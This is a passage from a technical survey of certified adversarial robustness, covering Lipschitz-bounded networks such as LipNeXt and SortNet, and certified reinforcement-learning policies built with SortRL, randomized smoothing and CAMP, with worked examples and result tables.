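The infinite series and the matrix inverse both take a lot of computation for large layers. Almost-orthogonal layers, which Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert introduced in 2022, avoid them by dividing each column i of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. If θ has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the rows of θᵀθ are (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the divisors are √2 and √3. The resulting matrix has singular values 1 and about 0.41, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, but it still shrinks one direction. In experiments, training tends to bring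 such layers close to orthogonality.

Most layers in an image network are convolutions, which apply the same small weighted sum at every position in the image. They are harder to make orthogonal because a convolution written as a matrix is enormous. A Fourier transform splits that matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each of these orthogonal, but the network then has to compute Fourier transforms in every layer.

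A third approach changes the training algorithm. The weights start as an orthogonal matrix W, and each step multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix, exp(A), where A is small and computed from the gradient. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays in the set of orthogonal matrices (the orthogonal manifold) and needs no conversion when the network runs.

### Sorting and absolute values instead of ReLU

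ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so it never breaks the bound, but it shortens vectors by setting their negative entries to 0. For example, the absolute value |x| has constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which has constant √2, and the output layer also has constant √2. Dividing both layers by √2 brings each within the bound of 1, but the network then computes |x|/2. This halves the slope and any radius the network can certify.

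*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), by Anil, Lucas and Grosse, proposed GroupSort, an activation that avoids this loss. It divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. With the same scaled first layer, sorting the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and an output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns exactly |x|. Using the absolute value as the activation works equally well, since it only changes signs.

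*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) compared small ReLU and GroupSort networks with layers of width 20. ReLU networks with orthogonalized weights fitted the target functions worse than GroupSort networks did, because the ReLU networks' Lipschitz constants were far below the permitted 1. Unconstrained ReLU networks did slightly better than GroupSort networks on clean data, but they overfitted noisy data, with Lipschitz constants of up to about 2.7.

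The case against ReLU depends on the architecture, however. A residual layer adds its input to its output, and the residual layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1 and a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that residual ReLU networks built to have Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant arbitrarily closely on a bounded set. Anil and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for GroupSort in the ℓ∞ norm. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has proved the corresponding result for functions with several outputs, which policies usually have.

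### Training for large margins

A known Lipschitz constant certifies only a tiny radius if the margin is close to zero. A network with constant 1 needs a margin of about 0.2 to certify an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the standard test radius for these networks, and a margin of 1.41 to certify a radius of 1.

An ordinary classifier can lower its training loss by scaling up all its scores, which enlarges the margins without moving the decision boundary. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can't do this, so it has to move the boundary away from the training examples, and the loss function has to encourage this. One common method subtracts √2·ε from the correct label's score before computing the loss, so that this score must exceed the others by at least the margin that a radius of ε requires.

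The choice of ε involves a trade-off between certified robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an almost-orthogonal network certified 49.0 percent of the test images at radius 108/255 but classified only 71.6 percent of the unaltered images correctly. A later network classified 85.0 percent correctly but certified 43.3 percent at the same radius.

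If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, no classifier can give both a radius above D/2. For most pairs of photographs, D/2 is much larger than 1. Two images with 150,528 pixel values that typically differ by 0.1 per value are about 39 apart, so their limit is about 19. The limit therefore doesn't explain why certifying a radius of 1 is so hard in practice.

### LipNeXt

The largest networks of this kind, with up to 2 billion parameters, are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Most earlier designs had at most 32 million, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Every part of a LipNeXt network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

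LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal during training. Each update is small, so the first few terms of the exponential series are enough. When the size of A is below 0.05, the training algorithm uses I + A + A²/2. The resulting matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I + A⁴/4, which differs from the identity by less than two millionths per step. This error always stretches vectors, so it would slowly push the Lipschitz constant above 1. To correct it, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

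LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one number per position) preserves the length of every image only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

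The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each cell gives the accuracy on unchanged images, followed by the certified robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated ℓ2 radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius.

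| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about 8 percentage points higher than LiResNet's. At 36/255, it is only half a point higher than that of the best earlier network, although LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. BRONet was trained with extra images from a generative model, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. LipNeXt is efficient for its size. On the same hardware, a pass through the training data takes 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter version and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

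Larger versions might do better. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the layers from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, and the gains hadn't levelled off. Extra depth helped much less, since going from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 added 0.6 points.

These radii are small when every pixel can change. An ℓ∞ change of size r in n coordinates can have an ℓ2 size of up to r√n, so an ℓ2 radius must be divided by √n to give a certified ℓ∞ radius. For 150,528 pixel values, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 becomes about 0.0004, less than a tenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Even an ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes less than one step. For a policy with four sensor readings, the divisor is only 2. For larger observations, designers can bound the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant directly, as in SortNet, which Nie and colleagues use for their policies.

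The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If 64 successive matrices each stretched vectors by 0.1 percent, the true constant could be 1.066 instead of 1, and the certified radii would be too large by that factor. Other Lipschitz networks estimate their layers' constants with the power method, which approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early underestimates it. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a flawed certifier classified 98.42 percent of handwritten digits as robust at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

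### The cost in accuracy

LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, classifies 57.0 percent of the ImageNet test images correctly. Hu and colleagues do not report an unconstrained network for comparison, but ResNet-50, a standard classifier from 2015 with about 25 million parameters, gets roughly 76 percent right, and the best unconstrained networks exceed 90 percent. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where good unconstrained classifiers exceed 95 percent. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, got 92.7 percent right and certified 81.7 percent at a radius of 36/255.

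Part of the loss in accuracy comes from training for larger margins. The two large ImageNet models have the same architecture and size, but the one trained for radius 1 is 16 points less accurate on unchanged images than the one trained for radius 36/255.

The Lipschitz bound alone doesn't cause this loss, because dividing an accurate network's scores by a large enough number satisfies the bound without changing any decisions. Learning a function that is accurate and also has large margins seems to need more data and larger networks. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy. When trained without generated images, larger LipNeXt models were more accurate on unchanged CIFAR-10 images but certified fewer of them at the larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

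LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 15.8 points below its ordinary accuracy because it classifies that share of images correctly but can't certify them. Some of these images may still have an exact radius larger than 36/255.

Zhang and colleagues keep the accuracy of a pretrained network by leaving it unchanged and adding a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every tested attack within the chosen radius, but only 62 to 82 percent of those rejections came with a formal guarantee. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6 percent of the unaltered images. That figure fell to 32.2 percent when the classifier had already been trained on attacked images.

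### Why attention layers don't fit

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image models, use attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. For each vector in its input sequence, an attention layer computes products with all the vectors in the sequence, turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average. The input affects both the values in the average and their weights.

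A sequence of three numbers, t, M and −M, shows the problem when all the layer's learned weights equal 1. At t = 0, the layer weights the three numbers equally and its first output is 0. A small increase in t shifts weight from −M to M, and the output rises with slope (2M² + 1)/3. The slope is 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100, and it grows without limit as M grows, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. If the inputs are bounded, a finite constant exists, but it may be very large.

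Researchers have made the Lipschitz constant of attention finite by replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every component of a transformer with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt mixes positions by shifting instead of using attention layers.

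### A built-in bound does not make the exact radius easy

A network with a known Lipschitz constant has a certificate that is quick to compute, but its exact radius can still be as hard to compute as any other network's. For any ReLU network with scores g, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound K on the network's constant. This is fast in the ℓ∞ norm because it requires only row sums. The scores g/K then have a constant of at most 1. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the original and rescaled networks choose the same action and have the same robust radius at every observation.

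If a polynomial-time method could find exact radii for all ReLU networks with a proven Lipschitz constant of at most 1, it could therefore find them for all ReLU networks, which is impossible unless P = NP. By the same reasoning, no polynomial-time method can guarantee these networks an ℓ∞ certificate within a fixed factor of the true radius, because Froese and colleagues' construction rules this out for ReLU networks in general.

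Restricting a network to orthogonal weights and absolute values doesn't seem to avoid the problem. Any matrix with an ℓ2 constant of at most 1 is a block of some larger orthogonal matrix. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, a network can compute it with a rotation, an absolute value and a second rotation. With extra coordinates to hold the unwanted outputs, a network of orthogonal layers can therefore reproduce the rescaled scores, at least in exact arithmetic.

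Rescaling doesn't improve the certificate either, because it divides the margin and the bound on the Lipschitz constant by the same K. LipNeXt's certificates are useful because its layers keep the bound tight and its training enlarges the margins.

For the clause network from the hardness proof, an easily computed certificate can come close to the robust radius, even though the exact radius is hard to compute. At the centre of the box, A's margin is m/2 − 1/6, where m is the number of clauses. Inside the box, an ℓ∞ change of size r raises each clause's contribution to B's score by at most r, so A's margin has Lipschitz constant at most m there. Dividing the margin by m gives a certificate of ½ − 1/(6m). The robust radius equals this certificate if the formula is satisfiable and is larger if it isn't, so determining whether the certificate is exact requires deciding whether the formula is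 satisfiable.

Certificates are usually looser than this, especially where the scores change slowly. At (−1, 0) in the two-ReLU policy, the margin is 1 and the Lipschitz constant of A's lead is 2, so the certificate is ½, as at (0, 0). But A's score is flat around (−1, 0), and the nearest observation where B's score equals A's is (0, 1), at ℓ∞ distance 1.

For a policy with two actions, the signed distance to the decision boundary is a score with no such slack. It is positive where A wins and negative where B wins. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its absolute value is the robust radius, so the certificate is exact at every observation. Some researchers train classifiers towards this score by making the gradient's length exactly 1. Evaluating the signed distance for a given network requires computing its exact radius, so the hardness result still holds.

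## Certified policies in reinforcement learning: a Lipschitz network and a smoothed one

An agent's actions determine which states it meets later, whereas an image classifier's error on one image doesn't affect the next. If a disturbance makes a driving policy steer left once, all its later camera images differ from what it would otherwise have seen. An episode (one run of the task) can also contain thousands of decisions, so the agent needs a certificate at every state it visits, often within milliseconds.

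### An adversary who changes only the observations

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. In state s the agent takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and the action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the state-adversarial version, in which an adversary replaces s at each step with some ŝ from an allowed set, such as all observations within ℓ∞ distance ε of s. The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment still moves from the true state s, just as tampering with a car's camera signal doesn't move the car.

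If the policy's robust radius exceeds ε at every state the agent can reach, this adversary cannot change any of the agent's actions. The first action is the same as without the attack, so the next state has the same probabilities, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. A guarantee about single actions therefore also protects the reward of the whole episode.

When some actions change, much less is known about the reward. Nie and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times the square root of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between s and ŝ. If each step discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99, the constant is about 14,000 times the largest possible reward for a single step, but the total discounted rewards of two policies can't differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound therefore gives no information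 unless the divergence is below about 0.0002.

Training directly against the worst adversary is also difficult because, as Nie and colleagues note, finding that adversary is NP-hard. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) adds that there may be no optimal policy that applies one fixed rule to the current observation. Two different states can produce the same perturbed observation, and each may need a different action.

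The agent sees only ŝ, so it can't compute the certificate at s. But if the certificate at ŝ exceeds ε, then s lies within the certified ball around ŝ, and the policy would have chosen the same action at s.

At some states the certificate will be too small. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes one way to choose an action anyway, called CARRL, which Björn Lütjens and colleagues proposed in 2020. CARRL uses fast relaxations to compute a lower bound on each action's score over all observations within ε, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

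### SortRL: a neuron that sorts its inputs

SortRL, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses policies built from a network called SortNet. A SortNet neuron adds its own shift bᵢ to each input xᵢ, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum. The i-th largest value gets the weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where ρ is a fixed number from 0 up to but not including 1. Nie and colleagues use ρ = 0.3, so the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. For example, if the absolute values are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the output is

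0.7 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.063 × 0.3 ≈ 0.544.

With ρ = 0, only the largest value counts, and the neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and the point −b.

The neuron has ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant at most 1. Suppose every input changes by at most r.

1. Adding a shift doesn't affect the size of the changes, and taking absolute values can't enlarge them.
2. Sorting can't enlarge them either. Before the change, at least k values were as large as the k-th largest. Each of them falls by at most r, so the new k-th largest is at most r lower. The same argument in reverse shows that it is at most r higher.
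3. The weights are positive and add up to less than 1, so the weighted sum changes by at most r.

Every neuron in the first layer therefore changes by at most r, so every neuron in the second does too, and so on up to the action scores.

Suppose a SortRL policy gives three actions the scores −0.20, −0.26 and −0.41. The scores are negative because SortRL reverses the sign of the last layer's outputs, which resemble distances, so the policy chooses the action with the smallest distance. The margin between the top two scores is 0.06. Because L is at most 1, the ℓ∞ certificate margin/(2L) becomes margin/2, which gives a certified radius of 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is between 7 and 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

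An attacker can reduce the certificate that the agent computes. With ε = 0.02, the action in this example is safe, but the attacker can lower the margin at ŝ by up to 0.04, to 0.02. The agent then computes a certificate of only 0.01, which is less than ε, so it can't confirm that its action is the right one. Confirmation is guaranteed only if the margin at the true state is above 4ε.

### Why ordinary layers fail in the ℓ∞ norm

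Designers could also bound the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network by requiring the absolute values of each neuron's weights to sum to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SortNet, proves that such networks have very small certificates even on simple logical functions.

The "or" function shows why. A policy observes d inputs and should choose B if any is 1, and A if all are 0. The all-zero observation and the d observations with a single 1 are all at ℓ∞ distance 1 from each other, so a radius of ½ is possible at each of them.

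Switching input i from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer neuron by the absolute value of its i-th weight. Over all d inputs these changes add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/d. An activation function with Lipschitz constant 1 can't increase them. A neuron in the next layer combines them with absolute weights that again add up to at most 1, so its average change is also at most 1/d, and the same bound holds at any depth. Each action's score therefore changes by at most 1/d on average, and the gap between the two scores by at most 2/d. The change in the gap is the sum of A's margin at the all-zero point and B's margin at the point where input i is 1. For some input this sum is at most 2/d, so one of the two margins is at most 1/d, and the certificate at that point is at most 1/(2d).

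For an 84 by 84 image, which has 7,056 pixels, that is about 0.00007 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every nonconstant logical function that depends only on how many inputs are 1.

The limit applies to the certificate, and the exact radius can be much larger. An unconstrained ReLU network can compute the largest of its inputs exactly. If B's score is this maximum and A's score is always ½, the exact radius is ½ at all these observations. Rescaling the scores to meet the weight limits doesn't change that radius, but at least one of the certificates is then 1/(2d) or less.

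A single SortNet neuron with ρ = 0 and no shifts also computes the largest absolute input, with Lipschitz constant 1. Networks that sort values in pairs can also avoid the limit, but Zhang and colleagues show that their depth must grow in proportion to d for some logical functions. Two layers of ℓ∞-distance neurons can represent any logical function.

### Copying an ordinary policy

A SortNet is hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its neurons never output negative numbers, so the values drift upwards from layer to layer unless the network subtracts each layer's average output. That average keeps shifting during training because the agent visits different states as it improves.

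Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary policy first and use it as a teacher. They record 50,000 states with the teacher's actions for simple control tasks and 100,000 for video games, then train the SortNet to predict those actions. Where the SortNet already chooses the teacher's action, a second loss term increases the margin until it reaches about 2ε. Training emphasizes the imitation loss at first and the margin loss later.

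Sorting is slow, so training uses random sampling instead. Each sample keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ and takes the largest value kept. The result is the largest value overall with probability 1 − ρ, and the second largest with probability ρ(1 − ρ), since the largest must be dropped and the second largest kept. These probabilities are the weights in the sorted sum, so the average over many samples approaches the neuron's true output.

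### SortRL's results

The table shows average scores on four Atari games. At every frame, a 10-step gradient attack changed each pixel by at most the stated amount. DQN is the ordinary deep Q-network, which learns to predict the future reward of each action. RADIAL-DQN, one of the strongest earlier robust methods, adds a training loss based on robustness bounds. The last column gives the share of actions with a certificate of at least 1/255.

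| Game | Policy | No attack | 1/255 | 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.82% |
| | SortRL | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| Road Runner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99.42% |
| | SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −20.9 | 0% |
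| | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.49% |
| | SortRL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 98.17% |
| | SortRL | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,318 | 99.69% |

A change of one brightness step per pixel ruins the ordinary policies. SortRL keeps almost all of its score even at five steps, and without an attack it scores about as well as its DQN teacher. On the four control tasks, which include pole balancing and landing a spacecraft, SortRL also generally does better than its teacher under attack, but on two of them it earns slightly less reward when there is no attack.

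Only the last column contains guarantees. The scores under attack are upper bounds on the score against the worst adversary. On Bank Heist at ε = 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 1,183 in this test but only 519 in another test with stronger attacks, where SortRL scored 1,299. Gradient attacks may also be weaker against SortNet than against other networks, since most of a neuron's gradient goes to its single largest input.

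Some states also remain uncertified. If these occurred independently, an episode of 1,000 decisions would have about a 4 percent chance of having every action certified on Bank Heist, and an 82 percent chance on Road Runner. An uncertified action doesn't necessarily reduce the reward, but after one, the argument that the episode is unaffected no longer holds.

The video-game policies end in two ordinary linear layers that can magnify changes, so half the margin is not a valid certificate for them by itself. Nie and colleagues say that they use interval bounds (a range for every neuron) to ensure the robustness of these layers. But their formula for the certified share still counts the states with a margin of at least 2ε, and they don't explain how the interval bounds relate to it. The simple proof fully covers their control policies, which consist of SortNet layers only.

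### How the choice of layer affects control policies

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares four ways of bounding a policy's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. Three are familiar from image classifiers: spectral normalization (dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value), almost-orthogonal layers, and orthogonal layers from the Cayley transform. The fourth, the Sandwich layer, places an activation function between two matrices and bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer, so each matrix may stretch some signals as long as the layer doesn't.

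The next table shows their results on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. L is the proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a gradient search found. The last column gives the ℓ2 size of the smallest attack that made the policy lose.

| Layers | Score, L = 10 | Score, L = 20 | Score, L = 100 | Steepest slope, L = 10 | Smallest winning attack, L = 10 |
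|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | −19.4 | −18.7 | 14.8 | 2.8 | – |
| Almost orthogonal | −16.9 | −9.3 | 8.9 | 3.0 | – |
| Cayley | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 9.0 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 6.9 | over 200 |

An unconstrained network scored 20.1, had a slope of at least 738, and lost under an attack of size 19.5. The Sandwich policy with L = 10 scored less than a point lower and withstood attacks ten times as large.

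With spectral normalization and L = 10, the search found no slope above 2.8, so the policy seems to have used less than a third of the sensitivity it was allowed. It never learned to win. At L = 100 it did, but an attack of 21.3 was enough to beat it, hardly more than it took to beat the unconstrained network. Robustness depends on more than a tight bound, though. The Cayley policy came closer to its limit than the Sandwich policy but was less robust, which Barbara and colleagues attribute to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent.

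These averages come from four trained networks per setting and 20 games each. The attack sizes are again upper bounds on robustness, and Barbara and colleagues report no certified radii.

### When actions are continuous

The other task was to swing a pendulum upright by applying a torque. The robust radius as defined so far is useless here because almost any change in the observation changes the torque slightly, so the radius is zero at nearly every state. But the Lipschitz bound L still limits how much the torque changes. If a change of up to η in the torque is acceptable, any disturbance to the observation of size up to η/L is safe.

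With L = 4 and an attack of size 0.11, the output can change by at most 0.44, on a torque range from −1 to 1. In the experiment, the policy with this bound kept the pendulum upright under such an attack, with small oscillations, while the unconstrained policy let it fall. The unconstrained policy also let it fall when the measurements were delayed by 0.1 seconds. Without disturbances, the two policies earned almost equal rewards, −157 and −153. But a slightly stricter bound, L = 3, made performance worse. The best way to swing up a pendulum involves sudden reversals of torque, which a very smooth policy can't produce.

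The bound alone doesn't prove that the pendulum stays upright. Small errors in torque can add up over time, so a proof would also need a model of how the pendulum responds.

### Certifying a policy by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works with any network. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard definition, from Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019). The smoothed network returns the output that the original network produces most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input. For a policy, the output is the action.

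Let p be the probability that the policy chooses action a under this noise at s. If an attacker moves the observation by δ, the cloud of noisy observations moves with it, and p may fall. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, shows how far. The worst case is a policy whose decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to δ, and there the probability falls to

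Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above ½, so a remains the most common action, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.2 × 2.33, about 0.47.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a lower bound p_L from sampling. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to the answers of a medical model that takes images and text as input. It states the resulting radius σΦ⁻¹(p_L) with confidence 1 − α, where α is the probability that the sampling gives a misleading result.

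The number of samples limits the radius, even if every sample agrees. If p were below α^(1/n), the probability that all n samples agree would be less than α, so α^(1/n) is the best possible lower bound. With α = 0.001, 100 samples can certify at most 1.5σ, 1,000 samples 2.46σ, and 100,000 samples 3.81σ. Zhang and colleagues give 100,000 samples as typical for one image. An agent that must act in real time could use a few hundred, which a GPU can run as one batch, but the certified radius would be smaller.

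The failure probability α applies to each decision separately. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 decisions per episode, as many as 63 percent of episodes could contain a false certificate. Setting α to one in a million keeps the risk for the whole episode below 0.001, and the largest radius that 1,000 samples can certify only falls from 2.46σ to 2.21σ.

The certificate applies to the smoothed policy, whose decisions can differ from those of the original. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains policies that steer several agents to their goals without collisions. Smoothing them with σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate without attacks to about 65 percent, so the unsmoothed policy is the one meant for use, even though the certificate gives no guarantee for it. The certificate serves only as a check on how smooth the unsmoothed policy has become through training.

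CROP, a framework that Fan Wu and colleagues published in 2022, certifies single actions by averaging each action's predicted reward over the noise, as Li and colleagues explain. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, derive a radius of the same kind. If all the averages lie between l and u, and the two highest are Q₁ and Q₂, the action can't change within

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − l)/(u − l)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − l)/(u − l))].

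For predicted rewards between 0 and 10, averages of 8 and 5, and σ = 0.2, the radius is about 0.084.

CROP can also bound an episode's total reward by following every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. Where an action has no certificate, the search has to follow the alternatives too. With two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps, there are about a million sequences.

### Certifying the return of an episode

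Policy Smoothing, by Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, avoids this search by certifying the expected return, the average total reward of an episode. At each step the agent adds one random noise vector to its observation and acts on the result, with no need for a vote. The attacker has a single ℓ2 budget τ for the episode, so the changes δ₁, δ₂, … must satisfy √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ τ.

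The usual smoothing proof doesn't cover this attacker, who can watch how the agent responds to earlier noise before choosing the next change. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that such an attacker can do no more damage than one who spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. The formula for a single decision therefore applies to whole episodes. If an episode without attack returns at least C with probability p, then under attack it does so with probability at least

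Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ).

Suppose a pole-balancing policy earns the full 200 points in at least 99 percent of noisy episodes. Its certified expected return is then at least 182 for a budget of σ, 126 for 2σ and 50 for 3σ. For policies with many possible returns, the certificate sums these bounds over all thresholds C.

To estimate the probabilities, Wang and colleagues play 10,000 noisy episodes for each certification. For games with many possible scores, they subtract √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) from each probability, where m is the number of episodes, using an inequality that holds for all thresholds at once. With m = 10,000 and α = 0.001, they subtract about 0.02. At τ = σ, even a policy that scores perfectly in every episode could then get a certificate of at most 86 percent of the maximum score.

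Earlier work only added noise to the observations during training. The training method CAMP also increases the gap between the two highest predicted rewards under noise. Increasing this gap within ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate future rewards, so CAMP trains a second network normally and trains the main network to imitate its choices.

Wang and colleagues tested CAMP on pole balancing, highway driving and three Atari games. At the same noise and budget, its certified returns were generally higher than those of policies trained with noise alone. The largest gain was on a pole-balancing task in which the agent sees five successive observations at once, where CAMP with σ = 0.4 doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains on Atari were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most cases, for example 29.8 instead of 14.6 GPU-hours on Freeway.

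CAMP also shows how hard it is to certify every action. On pole balancing, Wang and colleagues recorded the smallest gap between the two best predicted rewards over 10,000 episodes. It was zero for policies trained with noise alone and about 0.0002 for the best CAMP policy. Even policies trained to have large gaps sometimes reach states where two actions are almost tied. Such ties may be harmless, for example when the pole is upright and a push in either direction will do. A certificate on the return can allow for harmless ties, unlike one that requires every action to stay the same.

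A policy with a high expected return can still do very badly in rare episodes. In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended the approach to a measure that penalizes variable returns, (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], where X is the return and a more negative β means more aversion to risk. A policy that earns 200 points in 90 percent of episodes and nothing in the rest averages 180, but scores 151 on this measure with β = −0.01. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large attack budgets. Too much aversion made policies overly cautious and lowered the bounds again.

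### Comparing the guarantees

| | SortRL | Smoothing, one action | Policy Smoothing and CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | the network's own action | the smoothed policy's action | the expected return of the noisy policy |
| Attacker's limit | ℓ∞, at every step | ℓ2, at every step | ℓ2, shared by the whole episode |
| Cost per decision | one run of the network | hundreds to 100,000 runs | one run with added noise |
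| Cost before deployment | teacher and imitation training | none beyond ordinary training | 10,000 test episodes |
| Chance of error | none in exact arithmetic | α per decision | α for the whole certificate |
| Effect on reward without attack | small on the tested games | success fell to about 65% in path finding | grows with the noise |

SortRL is the better choice against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly at every step. On an 84 by 84 image, an ℓ∞ change of 1/255 can have an ℓ2 size of 84/255, or 0.33. To certify that radius for one action with σ = 0.1, the larger of the two noise levels in CAMP's Atari tests, smoothing would need about 14,000 samples that all agree. With σ = 0.05, it would need about 300 billion. More noise would reduce the number of samples needed but hide more of the image. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that smoothing can't give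 useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius of order 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs.

The episode certificate is even further from covering this attacker. Changes of size 0.33 to each of 250 observations add up to an ℓ2 budget of 5.2, while CAMP's reported advantage on Freeway ends at a budget of 0.4. With σ = 0.1, the attacker's τ/σ is 52, and the certified return is practically zero.

Policy Smoothing has the advantage against an attacker who interferes rarely but strongly. A budget of 0.4 can change one pixel in one frame by 102 brightness steps. SortRL's largest tested ε on Freeway was 20 steps, and its published certificates cover only one. Policy Smoothing's episode certificate still limits the average damage from a 102-step change, whenever the attacker makes it.
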